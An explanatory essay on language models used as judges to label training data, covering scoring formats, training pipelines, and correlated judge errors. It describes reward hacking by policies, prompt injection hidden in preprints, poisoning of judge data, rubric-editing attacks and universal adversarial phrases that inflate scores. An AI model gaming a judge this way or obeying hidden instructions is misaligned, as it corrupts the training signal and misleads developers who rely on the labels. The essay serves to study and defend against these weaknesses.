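# LLM judges as labellers of training data: adversarial phrases, absolute and comparative scoring, and judge drift

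## How a language model labels training data

Developers build a chat model in two broad phases. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a large body of documents. In post-training, developers train the network to give the answers people want, using labels that mark the quality of an answer, such as a score out of five, a pass or fail, or a note that one answer is better than another. Sometimes a program can produce the label by running code against test cases or comparing a numerical answer with the known solution. No such program exists for a summary or a piece of advice. Developers used to pay people to label those, but increasingly they use a second language model instead.

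A large language model (LLM) that labels training data is called an LLM judge. Developers prompt or train it to assess a text and return a score, a preference or a verdict. The model being trained, whose answers the judge labels, is called the policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever maps a situation to an action; here the situation is a prompt and the action is an answer. In *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) write the judge as a function, R = P(X, C), where X is the text or texts to assess, C is the context (instructions, criteria and sometimes worked examples) and R is the result. The developer's standard of quality affects R only through C and whatever the judge learned in its own training.

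### One prompt, two answers

Suppose a user asks why bread goes stale faster in a refrigerator, and the policy writes two answers. Answer A explains that starch in the crumb recrystallises faster in the cold. Answer B is just as fluent but gives dry air as the cause. A is better, and the developer wants the label to reflect that.

The developer first writes a prompt for the judge. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, use a typical layout: a preamble that describes the task, optional examples with their correct labels, the item to assess, and a short ending that cues the verdict. Like any language model, the judge then computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so the developer can read the probabilities of the possible verdicts instead of relying on the one the judge writes. Lee and colleagues also tried a two-step version, in which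 the judge first writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict with that reasoning added to the prompt.

### Absolute scoring

In absolute scoring, which many papers call pointwise, the judge sees one answer and grades it alone. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, describe two ways of reading off the grade. The direct score is the number the judge writes. The expected score uses the probabilities behind that number. If the scale runs from 1 to K, and P(k) is the probability of the token for score k, rescaled so that the K probabilities add up to 1, then:

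expected score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + K × P(K)

Some invented figures for the bread answers, on a five-point scale:

| | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Direct score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.05 |
| Answer B | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.35 |

If the judge writes its most probable score, both answers get a 4, so the direct scores don't show which is better. The expected scores differ by 0.7. Expected scores are useful because they capture smaller differences, but calculating them requires access to the judge's probabilities, which not every commercial model provides. Raina and colleagues could not get these probabilities for GPT-3.5, so they used direct scores for that model.

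The coarsest absolute score is a binary verdict. In one prompt from *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), the judge receives a question, a reference answer and a response, and must output 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is not. A tester can use such verdicts to count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. The false-positive rate is the share of bad answers of a given kind that the judge accepts, so a judge that accepts 12 out of 200 has a rate of 6%. The rate is measured for each kind separately because the same judge might accept 2% of answers with an arithmetic slip and 40% of answers with an invented citation. A pooled rate would then depend mostly on how many of each the tester included.

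### Comparative scoring

In comparative (or pairwise) scoring the judge sees both answers and picks the better one. The order of presentation gets in the way here. Lee and colleagues found that it swayed their judges, the smaller ones especially. The usual remedy is to ask twice, with the order swapped, and average. Let F(i, j) be the probability the judge gives to text i being better than text j when i comes first. Raina and colleagues define the probability that i is better as:

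p_ij = ½ [F(i, j) + 1 − F(j, i)]

F(j, i) is the probability in favour of j when j comes first, so 1 − F(j, i) is the probability in favour of i in that call. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.80 when A comes first, and gives B 0.40 when B comes first, then p_AB = ½ (0.80 + 0.60) = 0.70. The same formula gives p_BA = 0.30, and p_AB and p_BA always add to 1.

A judge unaffected by order would have given B only 0.20 in the second call, so this judge is biased toward the answer shown first. Averaging the two calls offsets the bias but also hides it. If the second call had returned 0.55 for B, the judge would have favoured the first answer both times, yet the formula would still have produced a plausible score of 0.625 for A.

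In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) also let the judge declare a tie instead of choosing a winner. They note the standard complaints that absolute scores lack a point of comparison and can be badly calibrated, while pairwise preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

Absolute scoring takes N calls to the judge for N texts, while comparing every pair in both orders takes N(N − 1). Both formats need two calls for a single pair, but the gap grows quickly for larger sets. Raina and colleagues worked with SummEval, a benchmark with 16 machine-written summaries for each of 100 passages. Absolute scoring takes 16 calls per passage, or 1,600 for the whole benchmark. Full comparison takes 16 × 15 = 240 calls per passage, or 24,000 in total, and each summary's score is its average probability of winning. Doubling the number of texts roughly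 quadruples the number of calls needed for full comparison. A developer can compare only some of the pairs, but the ranking will be noisier.

### From the label to the policy

The simplest use of a label is to filter text. A developer collects many answers, has the judge score them, and keeps those above a threshold. A cut-off of 4 on the expected score keeps answer A and discards answer B. Supervised fine-tuning then adjusts the policy's parameters to make each token of the remaining answers more probable, while answer B has no effect on the policy. If the judge scores a bad answer above the threshold, the policy learns to imitate it. Judges can screen prompts in the same way. The Allen Institute for AI, which develops the open model family Olmo, reports in *Olmo 3* (2025) that it used GPT-5 to filter web-search questions for its training data, keeping those that required a search and had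 long, verifiable answers.

A second use keeps B in the data as the loser of a preference pair. In the older version of this method, the pairs train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. Lee and colleagues train theirs on the judge's probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model's numbers for A and B, written a and b, until eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) comes close to the judge's 0.70, which happens when a − b is near the natural logarithm of 0.70/0.30, about 0.85. The reward model generalises from such pairs to answers the judge never saw. In reinforcement learning, the policy then writes new answers, the reward model gives each a score, called the reward, and the algorithm raises the probability of answers that scored well. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and adjusts the policy directly, so that the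 winner of each pair gains probability relative to the loser.

The third route puts the judge inside the reinforcement learning loop and uses its score as the reward. In the version Lee and colleagues call direct-RLAIF, the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10, and the expected score is rescaled to run from −1 to 1. They wanted to avoid the staleness of a reward model, which learns from answers the policy wrote before training and has to score answers less and less like them as the policy changes. A judge in the loop needs no retraining on the new answers. However, it labels answers that its own earlier labels have already shaped, whereas in the other two routes it usually labels a fixed batch of text.

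The judge also has to run on every answer, so its speed matters. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts with a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations) on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The 8-billion-parameter judge took 10.7 times as long to judge. Training with the probe raised the policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643, compared with 0.594 when training with the larger judge.

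In one comparison in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, rewards from a prompted judge led to better results than rewards from a purpose-built reward model, with 71.4 against 68.6 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 and a wider margin on creative writing. The result is weaker than it looks because those benchmarks also use language models as judges.

### From human annotators to AI feedback

Training with preference pairs, a reward model and reinforcement learning began with human labels and was called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of human preferences. The Anthropic team wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They wrote roughly ten principles in plain language, had a model produce two answers to each harmful prompt, and used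 multiple-choice questions to ask a model which answer was better according to a given principle. They trained a preference model (their term for a reward model) on the choices and called the method "RL from AI Feedback", or RLAIF.

Bai and colleagues had some grounds for trusting the judge. They tested models on 438 comparisons of answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and found that larger models did better, especially when they reasoned in writing first. The trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would rival preference models trained on human labels. Bai and colleagues still used human labels for helpfulness, and they trained the preference model on both human and AI labels.

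Lee and colleagues trained one set of policies on a judge's preferences and another on human preferences, then had people compare the results. On summarisation, people preferred the AI-feedback policy to a fine-tuned baseline 71% of the time and the human-feedback policy 73% of the time. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. When people compared the two policies directly, they preferred each about equally often. On harmless dialogue, 88% of the AI-feedback policy's responses were harmless, compared with 76% of the human-feedback policy's. Lee and colleagues also estimated that labelling by model cost less than a tenth as much as human annotation.

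The practice understandably spread after that. People rather than the judge made the final comparisons, which makes the result more convincing. But the experiment covered only summaries and short dialogues, and it measured average quality, which can be high even when a judge has a high false-positive rate on some rare kind of answer.

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, RLHF estimates the probability that a human prefers one answer to another, and RLAIF uses the judge's probability instead. How well the judge's probability substitutes for the human one, and how its errors affect the trained policy, are empirical questions. Answering them requires held-out human labels, which the developer keeps out of the training data and the judge's prompt and uses only to check the judge. A label already used in either place is a poor test, like an exam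 whose answers the pupils have seen. Developers usually summarise the check with an agreement statistic, the simplest being the share of items on which judge and human make the same choice.

### Judges in current pipelines

*Olmo 3* gives an unusually open account of how a developer now uses judges. For the general-purpose Instruct model, the Allen Institute's team had a GPT model assess several answers to each prompt, then used the assessments to build preference pairs for DPO. The lowest-scoring answer was the rejected one, so a preference pair does not have to come from asking a judge to compare answers.

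The team first replaced the judge, GPT-4o, with the stronger GPT-4.1 and updated the models that wrote the answers, but the average score on a set of benchmarks was 55.4, compared with 55.5 for the older preference data. They suspected that the answers had all become too good to differ much. When they included answers from weak models and used the worst answer as the rejected one, the average rose to 57.4. Always preferring a large model's answer to a small model's, without a judge, gave 57.6, and combining the two sources of pairs gave 60.4. These results suggest that the judge's labels were useful mainly in combination with other preference pairs. The team also found that the GPT judge tended to prefer longer answers, and for chat data they capped the difference in length within a pair at 100 tokens.

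For reinforcement learning, the same team used an open model, Qwen3 32B, to score chat answers between 0 and 1, sometimes with a reference answer. Programs scored answers to tasks involving mathematics, code and precise instructions.

Other developers have the judge work through a checklist, or rubric. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write long research answers, the judge marks each rubric item 0, 0.5 or 1, and the reward is the weighted sum of the marks divided by the sum of the positive weights. An answer that fully meets an item of weight 3 and half meets an item of weight 1 earns 3.5/4, or 0.875. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 all describe such criteria somewhere in their training or data pipelines, and DeepSeek-V4 uses a generative reward model, in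 effect a judge, for tasks that are hard to verify. The survey adds that developers often document these practices only in part, so it is hard for outsiders to know how much of a commercial model's training relies on a judge.

In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, an LLM judge's score is the whole reward on general chat prompts. These prompts make up 21,387 of the 104,869 used for the reasoning model, about a fifth, and 29% of those used for the Instruct model.

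## Why a single judge is an exposed source of labels

A judge is a sole labeller when its outputs are the only labels a training process uses, as they are for Olmo 3's chat prompts.

Premise 1: The label depends on a text, and someone with an interest in the label controls that text.

Premise 2: The same judge labels every item, so a mistake on one item recurs on every item like it.

Premise 3: Training makes the policy more likely to produce whatever predicts a high label, including things the developer never meant to reward.

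Premise 4: With no second source of labels, nothing in the training data reveals the mistake.

Conclusion: One dependable error in the judge can change the trained model, and the developer's own figures won't show it.

Premise 1 is true as far as it goes, but it leaves out some of the people who can change a label.

### Who can bend a label

Both the source of a text and anyone who can change the judge or its prompt can distort the label. When a developer filters data, the source is an outside author, such as the owner of a web page. In reinforcement learning, it is the policy being trained. The developer's staff choose the judge and write its prompt, and an outside supplier may update the judge model.

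Most of the evidence that authors try to sway judges comes from academic peer review, where some reviewers hand their work to a chat model. In July 2025, reporters at Nikkei Asia found 17 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) with instructions to AI reviewers in white or tiny type. The instructions were to be positive or to leave out the paper's faults, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. Nature independently found 18 such preprints, whose authors claimed affiliation with 44 institutions in 11 countries. One co-author told Nikkei Asia that the text was meant to counter lazy reviewers who use AI. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin, who wrote *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025), doubted this explanation because the instructions consistently served the authors' interests.

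Language models sometimes follow instructions in a text they are supposed to assess. The organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning hid text in the papers they sent out for review, telling language models to include certain telltale phrases. The conference requires authors to review other submissions, and Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that the organisers caught about 2% of authors and rejected their papers. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) puts the number of reviewers caught in the hundreds.

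However, it is easier to get a stock phrase into a review than to get a better verdict. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a test of one of the hidden prompts from the preprints on two rejected conference papers, with GPT-4o as the reviewer. The model still included negatives when told to omit them, and its reviews were positive with or without the hidden prompt. The test is too small to settle much, but it is a reason not to assume that every hidden instruction works.

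Rewording a paper may work better than hiding text in it. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Gal (2026) rewrote abstracts without changing the science or knowing which model would review the paper. The strongest version succeeded about 38% of the time. It raised ratings on a ten-point scale by 1.31 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and by 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. It took about five minutes and cost about one dollar per paper, and the result was hard to distinguish from ordinary editing.

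People have continued to hide instructions to AI tools in documents since 2025. In November 2026 Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reported that Nick Brown, who looks for problems in published research, had found a hidden instruction in a figure in a biomechanics preprint. The publisher retracted the paper even though the journal version did not contain the instruction. In August 2026 Techdirt described a plaintiff without a lawyer who hid instructions to AI tools in court filings and hid more after the first ones were found.

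These cases show that authors will try to sway a model when its verdict matters to them, though none of these people was trying to affect a training label. A company that wants chat models to recommend its product would have a similar reason to sway a judge that screens web pages for training data.

A policy can learn to exploit a judge without anyone intending it, because reinforcement learning favours high-scoring answers regardless of why they scored well. The policy also gets a verdict on every answer it writes during training, whereas an author who submits a paper gets perhaps one. Tripathi and colleagues point out that a model can exploit features the judge happens to favour, such as an assertive tone, which makes the training signal misleading. This can lead to reward hacking, in which a policy learns to earn high scores without doing the task better.

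An attacker could also change the judge itself. An older worry was that someone would poison preference data by inserting wrong preferences, which a model trained on the data would then learn. Once judges took over the labelling, an attacker could instead poison the data used to train the judge. Al Masoud and colleagues summarise a 2025 experiment by Tong and colleagues in which poisoning 1% of a judge's training data tripled the score it gave the attacker's model.

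Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that an attacker can make a judge less accurate on chosen items by editing only the rubric, without changing the data or the judge's parameters. Their edited rubrics had to lower the judge's agreement with reference labels on a target set of items while preserving it on a separate benchmark. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, one edited rubric lowered accuracy on a harmlessness target from 82.6% to 54.7% while raising benchmark accuracy from 68.6% to 70.6%. Human raters who compared the old and new rubrics without knowing which was which tended to prefer the new ones, so a careful reviewer might well have approved the edit.

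The editor can also cause harm without bad intentions. When Ding and colleagues generated new rubrics with no feedback on how well they worked, accuracy on one helpfulness target fell from 61.9% to 57.2%, while benchmark accuracy again rose slightly. A supplier that updates the judge model without announcing it is also a third party of this kind.

### Random errors and shared errors

Every labeller makes mistakes, so premise 2 matters only if a judge's mistakes have a pattern. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random error from systematic error. Random error, which comes from ambiguous texts and chance variation in a model's output, pushes labels in no particular direction. Systematic error distorts them in a consistent and predictable way, as when a model always misclassifies a certain topic.

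Suppose a judge passes or fails 100,000 answers, half of which deserve to pass, and mislabels 5% of them regardless of what they contain. That gives 2,500 wrong passes and 2,500 wrong fails. Suppose also that 10,000 of the answers share some feature, such as a bulleted list, and that half of those deserve to pass. The judge passes 4,750 of the good ones and 250 of the bad ones. The total is 5,000, the same number as deserve to pass, so training a model on these labels wouldn't teach it to favour lists.

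A second judge makes no random errors but always passes an answer that contains a certain phrase. The phrase occurs in 1% of the answers, and all of those answers are bad.

| | Random errors | Phrase error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Good answers the judge fails | 2,500 | 0 |
| Bad answers the judge passes | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Agreement with the correct labels | 95% | 99% |
| Share of bad answers with the phrase that pass | 5% | 100% |

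The second judge scores higher on the usual agreement statistic, but all its errors are in the same direction, and a single feature predicts them perfectly.

Real judges have both kinds of error. Averaging a judge's repeated answers reduces the random error but not the error caused by the phrase. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) compares labels from Llama-3-70b with artificial label noise at a similar overall rate. The model's mistakes reflected relationships between the categories, and its accuracy varied more between categories than it did with the artificial noise. This pattern is weaker than the perfect one in the example, but the example is plausible because Raina and colleagues found short phrases in 2024 that raised a judge's score on almost any text.

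### What training does with each kind

Some reinforcement learning algorithms have the policy write several answers to one prompt, then reward each answer according to how far it beats the group's average. With the random errors above, good answers pass 95% of the time and bad ones 5%. The gap is 90 percentage points, where a perfect judge would give 100, so training pushes in the right direction a little more weakly. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives the general formula for the factor by which such errors shrink the signal:

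J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

Here J is 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.90. As long as J is above zero, good answers still pass more often than bad ones.

The formula assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is good. A phrase that makes the judge pass any answer breaks that assumption. If a judge has this fault as well as the errors the formula describes, a good answer without the phrase passes 95% of the time and a bad answer with it passes every time, so the policy gains more from using the phrase than from being right.

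The training method determines how quickly the phrase spreads. Suppose the developer uses the second judge as a filter and fine-tunes on the answers that pass. The training set then has 50,000 good answers and 1,000 bad ones, and the phrase's share grows from 1% to about 2%. A single round does little harm, and the judge with random errors would have let in more bad answers. Reinforcement learning repeats the selection on the policy's new answers. If answers without the phrase keep passing half the time, each round roughly doubles the odds of the phrase appearing, and after seven rounds more than half of the answers contain it.

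Premise 3 has a limit, however. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a policy can exploit a false positive only if it produces the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A strange string of characters that the policy never writes has no effect in reinforcement learning, even if it fools the judge every time, but it can still matter when an outside author supplies the text.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Dorner, Staab and Vechev (2026) trained models on arithmetic tasks and deliberately introduced errors into the reward. When the errors consistently rejected certain correct answers, the effect was much like that of random noise. When they consistently accepted certain wrong answers, some models stopped improving too early and others collapsed. The outcome depended on the pattern of errors rather than the overall error rate. Arithmetic is a simple setting and the errors were artificial,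 so the result is weak evidence of how often a real judge would cause a collapse. But it does weaken the common assumption that a judge with a low error rate is safe to train on.

Ding and colleagues also tested how their edited rubrics affected training. They used DPO to train one policy on labels from the original rubric and another on labels from the edited one. On the target prompts, a separate judge preferred the second policy only 40.2% of the time for helpfulness and 41.7% for harmlessness. In one example, the edited rubric favoured short answers, and the second policy gave one-word answers where a brief explanation would have been better. The separate judge was also a language model, which weakens the evidence somewhat, but reward models from other developers also favoured the first policy.

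### Where a second label could come from

If the developer searches the 100,000 labels and finds that every answer with the phrase passed, that doesn't prove the judge was wrong, because answers with a correct derivation might always pass too. To tell a deserved pass from an undeserved one, the developer needs a label that the judge didn't produce. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a narrower task, picking out the names of people, places and so on. Across four datasets, each with three sets of model-made labels, it found no single error pattern, and it needed a small set of clean labels to measure a model's pattern.

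Someone reading the answers would probably notice a policy repeating an odd phrase, but a reader who objects is already a second source of labels. A gradual shift toward shorter answers would be much harder to spot.

Many pipelines have rule-based checks as a second source of labels, and these tend to fail differently from LLM judges. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes LLM judges as prone to crediting wrong solutions, and rule-based checkers as prone to rejecting correct ones that come in an unexpected form. In one of its pipelines, a program checks each answer first, and a small language model then reviews "appeals" of the program's rejections. This rescues correct answers, but a successful appeal overrides the only other label, so a phrase that fools the language model could rescue wrong answers as well. Rule-based checks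 also cover only some tasks, and they give no protection on chat prompts where the judge is the only source of labels.

Another possibility is to let several judges vote. This works well if they make different mistakes, and researchers have recently measured how far they do. If r is the average correlation between the errors of n judges, a standard formula converts the panel into an equivalent number of independent judges:

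effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

A panel of n judges is equivalent to n independent judges when their average correlation r is 0, and to a single judge when r is 1. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human annotations per item. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel.

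More capable judges don't solve this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on 400 pairs of answers:

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
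| Frontier and small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The GPT, Claude and Grok judges made few errors, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using judges from different companies hardly helped, since the errors of frontier judges from different providers were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models. Adding weaker models made the panel more independent but less accurate than the best trio. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find the mistakes a panel shares, so the developer still needs labels from outside the panel.

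Human annotators share mistakes too. Tripathi and colleagues note that people also tend to favour assertive answers. A judge trained on human preferences may have learned the habit from them. Kohli's effective numbers on the three datasets were between 4.0 and 5.8 for human annotators and between 2.2 and 2.5 for the models. The comparison makes people look better than they are, because Kohli counts the majority of annotators as correct, so a mistake that most people make doesn't count as one. Even so, human labels that are no more accurate than the judge's on average are useful here if they are wrong on different items. For example, people can't see white text on a white page, so it doesn't sway them.

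These correlations come from ordinary items, and a panel may do better or worse under attack. Maloyan and Namiot, as reported by Al Masoud and colleagues, tried to sway judges with injected instructions. Average success rates were 50–68% against single open models and 27–44% against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but as low as 10–19% against committees of seven models with different architectures. A policy trained against a committee's verdict could make many more attempts than a fixed set of attacks allows, so 10–19% is probably not an upper limit.

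Voting helps much less against someone who can edit the judge's instructions, because every judge on the panel may use the same rubric. When Ding and colleagues had three judges vote, the panel recovered between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points of the accuracy lost to the edited rubrics. In the worst case, the loss was 27.9 points with one judge and 25.7 with three.

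## Universal adversarial phrases under absolute and comparative scoring

Most people who want a better label can change the text but not the rubric, and the easiest change is to add a few words to the end. A universal adversarial phrase is a short fixed string that raises a judge's assessment of almost any text it is added to, including texts its finder has never seen. Once a single search has found such a phrase, anyone can add it to as many texts as they like.

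The phrases that Raina and colleagues found in 2024 were odd strings of up to four words. They contained no instructions to the judge and no argument that the text was good. A human reader would probably think less of a summary that ended with one.

A hidden instruction, like the white text in the preprints, works only if the judge obeys it. Comparative scoring offers little protection against such instructions. In *The Ranking Blind Spot* (2025), one kind of instruction planted in a passage generally flipped between 82% and 100% of pairwise choices in that passage's favour. Both instructions and universal phrases can be reused on many texts, but a universal phrase raises the assessment without containing an instruction.

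Persuasive style is different again, because it changes the whole text and has to suit it. Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, built a program that selected edits to tone, length and formatting for each answer while keeping its meaning. The edited answers looked normal, but those that gained points from one judge often gained none from another. Style edits exploit distractor features, which are properties that are irrelevant to the criterion but affect the judge's score.

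### How Raina and colleagues tested the phrases

The experiment's judges were Flan-T5-XL (3 billion parameters), Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, none of which a developer would choose to label training data in 2026. The experiment still matters because it tested universal phrases on the same judge under both absolute and comparative scoring, which later work mostly hasn't done.

The texts came from two datasets with human ratings. In SummEval, people rated 16 summaries of each passage for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. In TopicalChat, they rated six machine-written replies for each of 60 conversations for coherence, continuity, engagingness and naturalness. The overall score in both datasets is the average of the four ratings. Raina and colleagues attacked the overall score on both datasets, as well as consistency on SummEval and continuity on TopicalChat. They chose these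 two criteria because the judges did about equally well on them under absolute and comparative scoring.

They used 20% of the passages and conversations to find phrases and kept 80% for testing. They used only two candidate texts for each passage or conversation, so each phrase was based on just 40 summaries or 24 replies. They found every phrase using Flan-T5-XL as the surrogate model. An attacker may not know which judge a developer uses, or may not be able to query it thousands of times, but can download a small model and hope that the phrase also works on the judge. They searched for a separate phrase for each combination of dataset, criterion and format, choosing words that raised the surrogate's average assessment of the training texts.

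Scores on a five-point scale can't be compared directly with probabilities of winning, so the main measure was average rank. The researchers added the phrase to one of a passage's 16 summaries, left the other 15 unchanged, and recorded where the judge ranked the altered summary. They repeated this for each of the 16 summaries and averaged the ranks. Without a phrase, the average is always 8.50 for 16 candidates and 3.50 for six, and a phrase that always puts the altered summary first lowers it to 1.

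### Results on the surrogate

These are the results for four-word phrases. The last column divides the improvement in rank by the largest improvement possible.

| Dataset and criterion | Format | Average assessment | Average rank | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, overall | Absolute | 3.73 → 4.74 | 8.50 → 1.03 | over 99% |
| SummEval, overall | Comparative | 50.0% → 51.3% | 8.50 → 7.96 | 7% |
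| SummEval, consistency | Absolute | 3.88 → 4.35 | 8.50 → 1.71 | 91% |
| SummEval, consistency | Comparative | 50.0% → 57.1% | 8.50 → 6.32 | 29% |
| TopicalChat, overall | Absolute | 2.93 → 4.63 | 3.50 → 1.07 | 97% |
| TopicalChat, overall | Comparative | 50.0% → 53.9% | 3.50 → 3.16 | 14% |
| TopicalChat, continuity | Comparative | 50.0% → 54.1% | 3.50 → 3.12 | 15% |

Under absolute scoring, almost any summary with the phrase beat all 15 rivals on overall quality. With only two words, the average rank was already 1.18. Under comparative scoring, the phrase had its largest effect on SummEval consistency, where it moved a text up about two places. This effect is much smaller, but a phrase that wins 57% of its comparisons still has an advantage that reinforcement learning could compound over many rounds.

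Longer phrases didn't reliably do better against comparative scoring. On SummEval overall, the average rank was 7.48 with one word, 9.75 with two, 6.97 with three and 7.96 with four. The two-word phrase worsened the rank of the text it was added to. A search that was steadily closing in on a weakness would have produced a smoother trend.

The ranks somewhat exaggerate how badly the absolute judge failed, because Flan-T5-XL hardly told the summaries apart to begin with. Its average scores for the 16 summarising systems all lay between 3.61 and 3.79, and its scores for overall quality had a rank correlation of only 0.25 with human scores. When scores are this close together, a modest increase can move a text to the top, and an increase of a full point certainly will.

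The rank matters if the developer uses the judge's scores to pick the winner of each preference pair, but a filter with a fixed threshold depends on the score itself. On SummEval overall, the phrase would do damage in both cases, since it raises the average summary's score above a cut-off of 4.

### Results on other judges

The abstract makes a strong claim about transfer: phrases found on the surrogate can inflate scores on unseen models so far that they predict the maximum whatever the text. Al Masoud and colleagues repeat the claim in their 2026 survey. The appendix of Raina and colleagues' paper supports it only in places. These are the average ranks under absolute scoring when the four-word phrases met the three other judges:

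| | SummEval, overall | SummEval, consistency | TopicalChat, overall | TopicalChat, continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 8.50 | 8.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.30 | 7.82 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.46 | 10.07 | 2.98 | 1.22 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.48 | 7.63 (one word) | 3.79 | 1.86 |

The attack clearly succeeded in five of the twelve results. In four others, the phrase made the rank worse. On SummEval overall, the phrase that had worked almost perfectly on the surrogate raised Llama-2's average score from 3.74 to 4.44 but lowered GPT-3.5's from 3.76 to 3.52.

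Even the successful attacks mostly fell short of the maximum score. Llama-2 ranked nearly every reply containing the phrase first for overall quality on TopicalChat, but gave those replies an average score of 3.09 out of 5. A filter set at 4 would still have rejected most of them. Only GPT-3.5's continuity scores fit the abstract's description of maximum scores well, averaging 4.85 after one word was added.

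The appendix prints identical figures for the surrogate and GPT-3.5 on continuity under absolute scoring, so one of the two tables must be a copying error. The figures are probably GPT-3.5's, because all thirty averages for individual systems are multiples of 1/48 after rounding. Whole-number scores on the 48 test conversations would produce such averages, and only GPT-3.5 gave whole-number scores. If the figures are GPT-3.5's, the surrogate's result is unknown, which is why the earlier table leaves it out.

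Longer phrases sometimes transferred worse. When GPT-3.5 scored overall quality on TopicalChat, a three-word phrase raised its average score from 2.57 to 3.61, but a four-word phrase lowered it to 2.36. Raina and colleagues suggest that a longer phrase may start to fit peculiarities of the surrogate. They also suggest that phrases transfer less well when the judge scores general quality than when it scores something specific like continuity. The results for GPT-3.5 and Mistral fit this second suggestion, but those for Llama-2 don't, and four combinations of dataset and criterion are too few to settle the question.

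An attacker who can search for phrases directly on the target model doesn't need to transfer them from another model. When Raina and colleagues searched on Llama-2 itself, the phrases they found worked at least as well under absolute scoring as the transferred ones.

The phrases found by attacking comparative scoring had at best a mild effect on Llama-2 and Mistral, which is unsurprising because they were also weak on the surrogate model. Raina and colleagues did not test GPT-3.5 in comparative mode, because of the cost, so the evidence that comparative scoring resists these phrases comes from three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

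### Why comparison might help

Raina and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that an absolute judge sees only the altered text, so the attacker just needs to find some unusual kind of input that the judge happens to score highly. A comparative judge also sees another text, and the phrase has to make the altered text win whatever that other text is.

The other explanation is that a fixed phrase would have to act in opposite directions depending on the order of the texts. The judge sees each pair in both orders and answers "A" for the first text or "B" for the second. The same phrase must therefore make "A" more likely when the altered text comes first and less likely when it comes second.

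Raina and colleagues tested the order explanation by running the comparison in one order only and searching for new phrases, so that each phrase had to meet only one demand. If opposite demands had protected the judge, its resistance should have fallen sharply.

The attack's effect barely changed when the altered text always appeared in the same position. With the altered text always first, the judge's average probability for that text rose from 41.5% to 50.0% at best, and the best average rank was 6.17. With it always second, the probability rose from 58.5% to 62.6%, and the best rank was 7.06. The best rank with both orders had been 6.97, so removing the opposite demands of the two orders improved the rank by less than one place. Under absolute scoring, the attack reached a rank of 1.03. Raina and colleagues conclude that some other aspect of comparison must account for most of comparative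 scoring's resistance to the attack. Al Masoud and colleagues nevertheless attribute the resistance to the competing demands.

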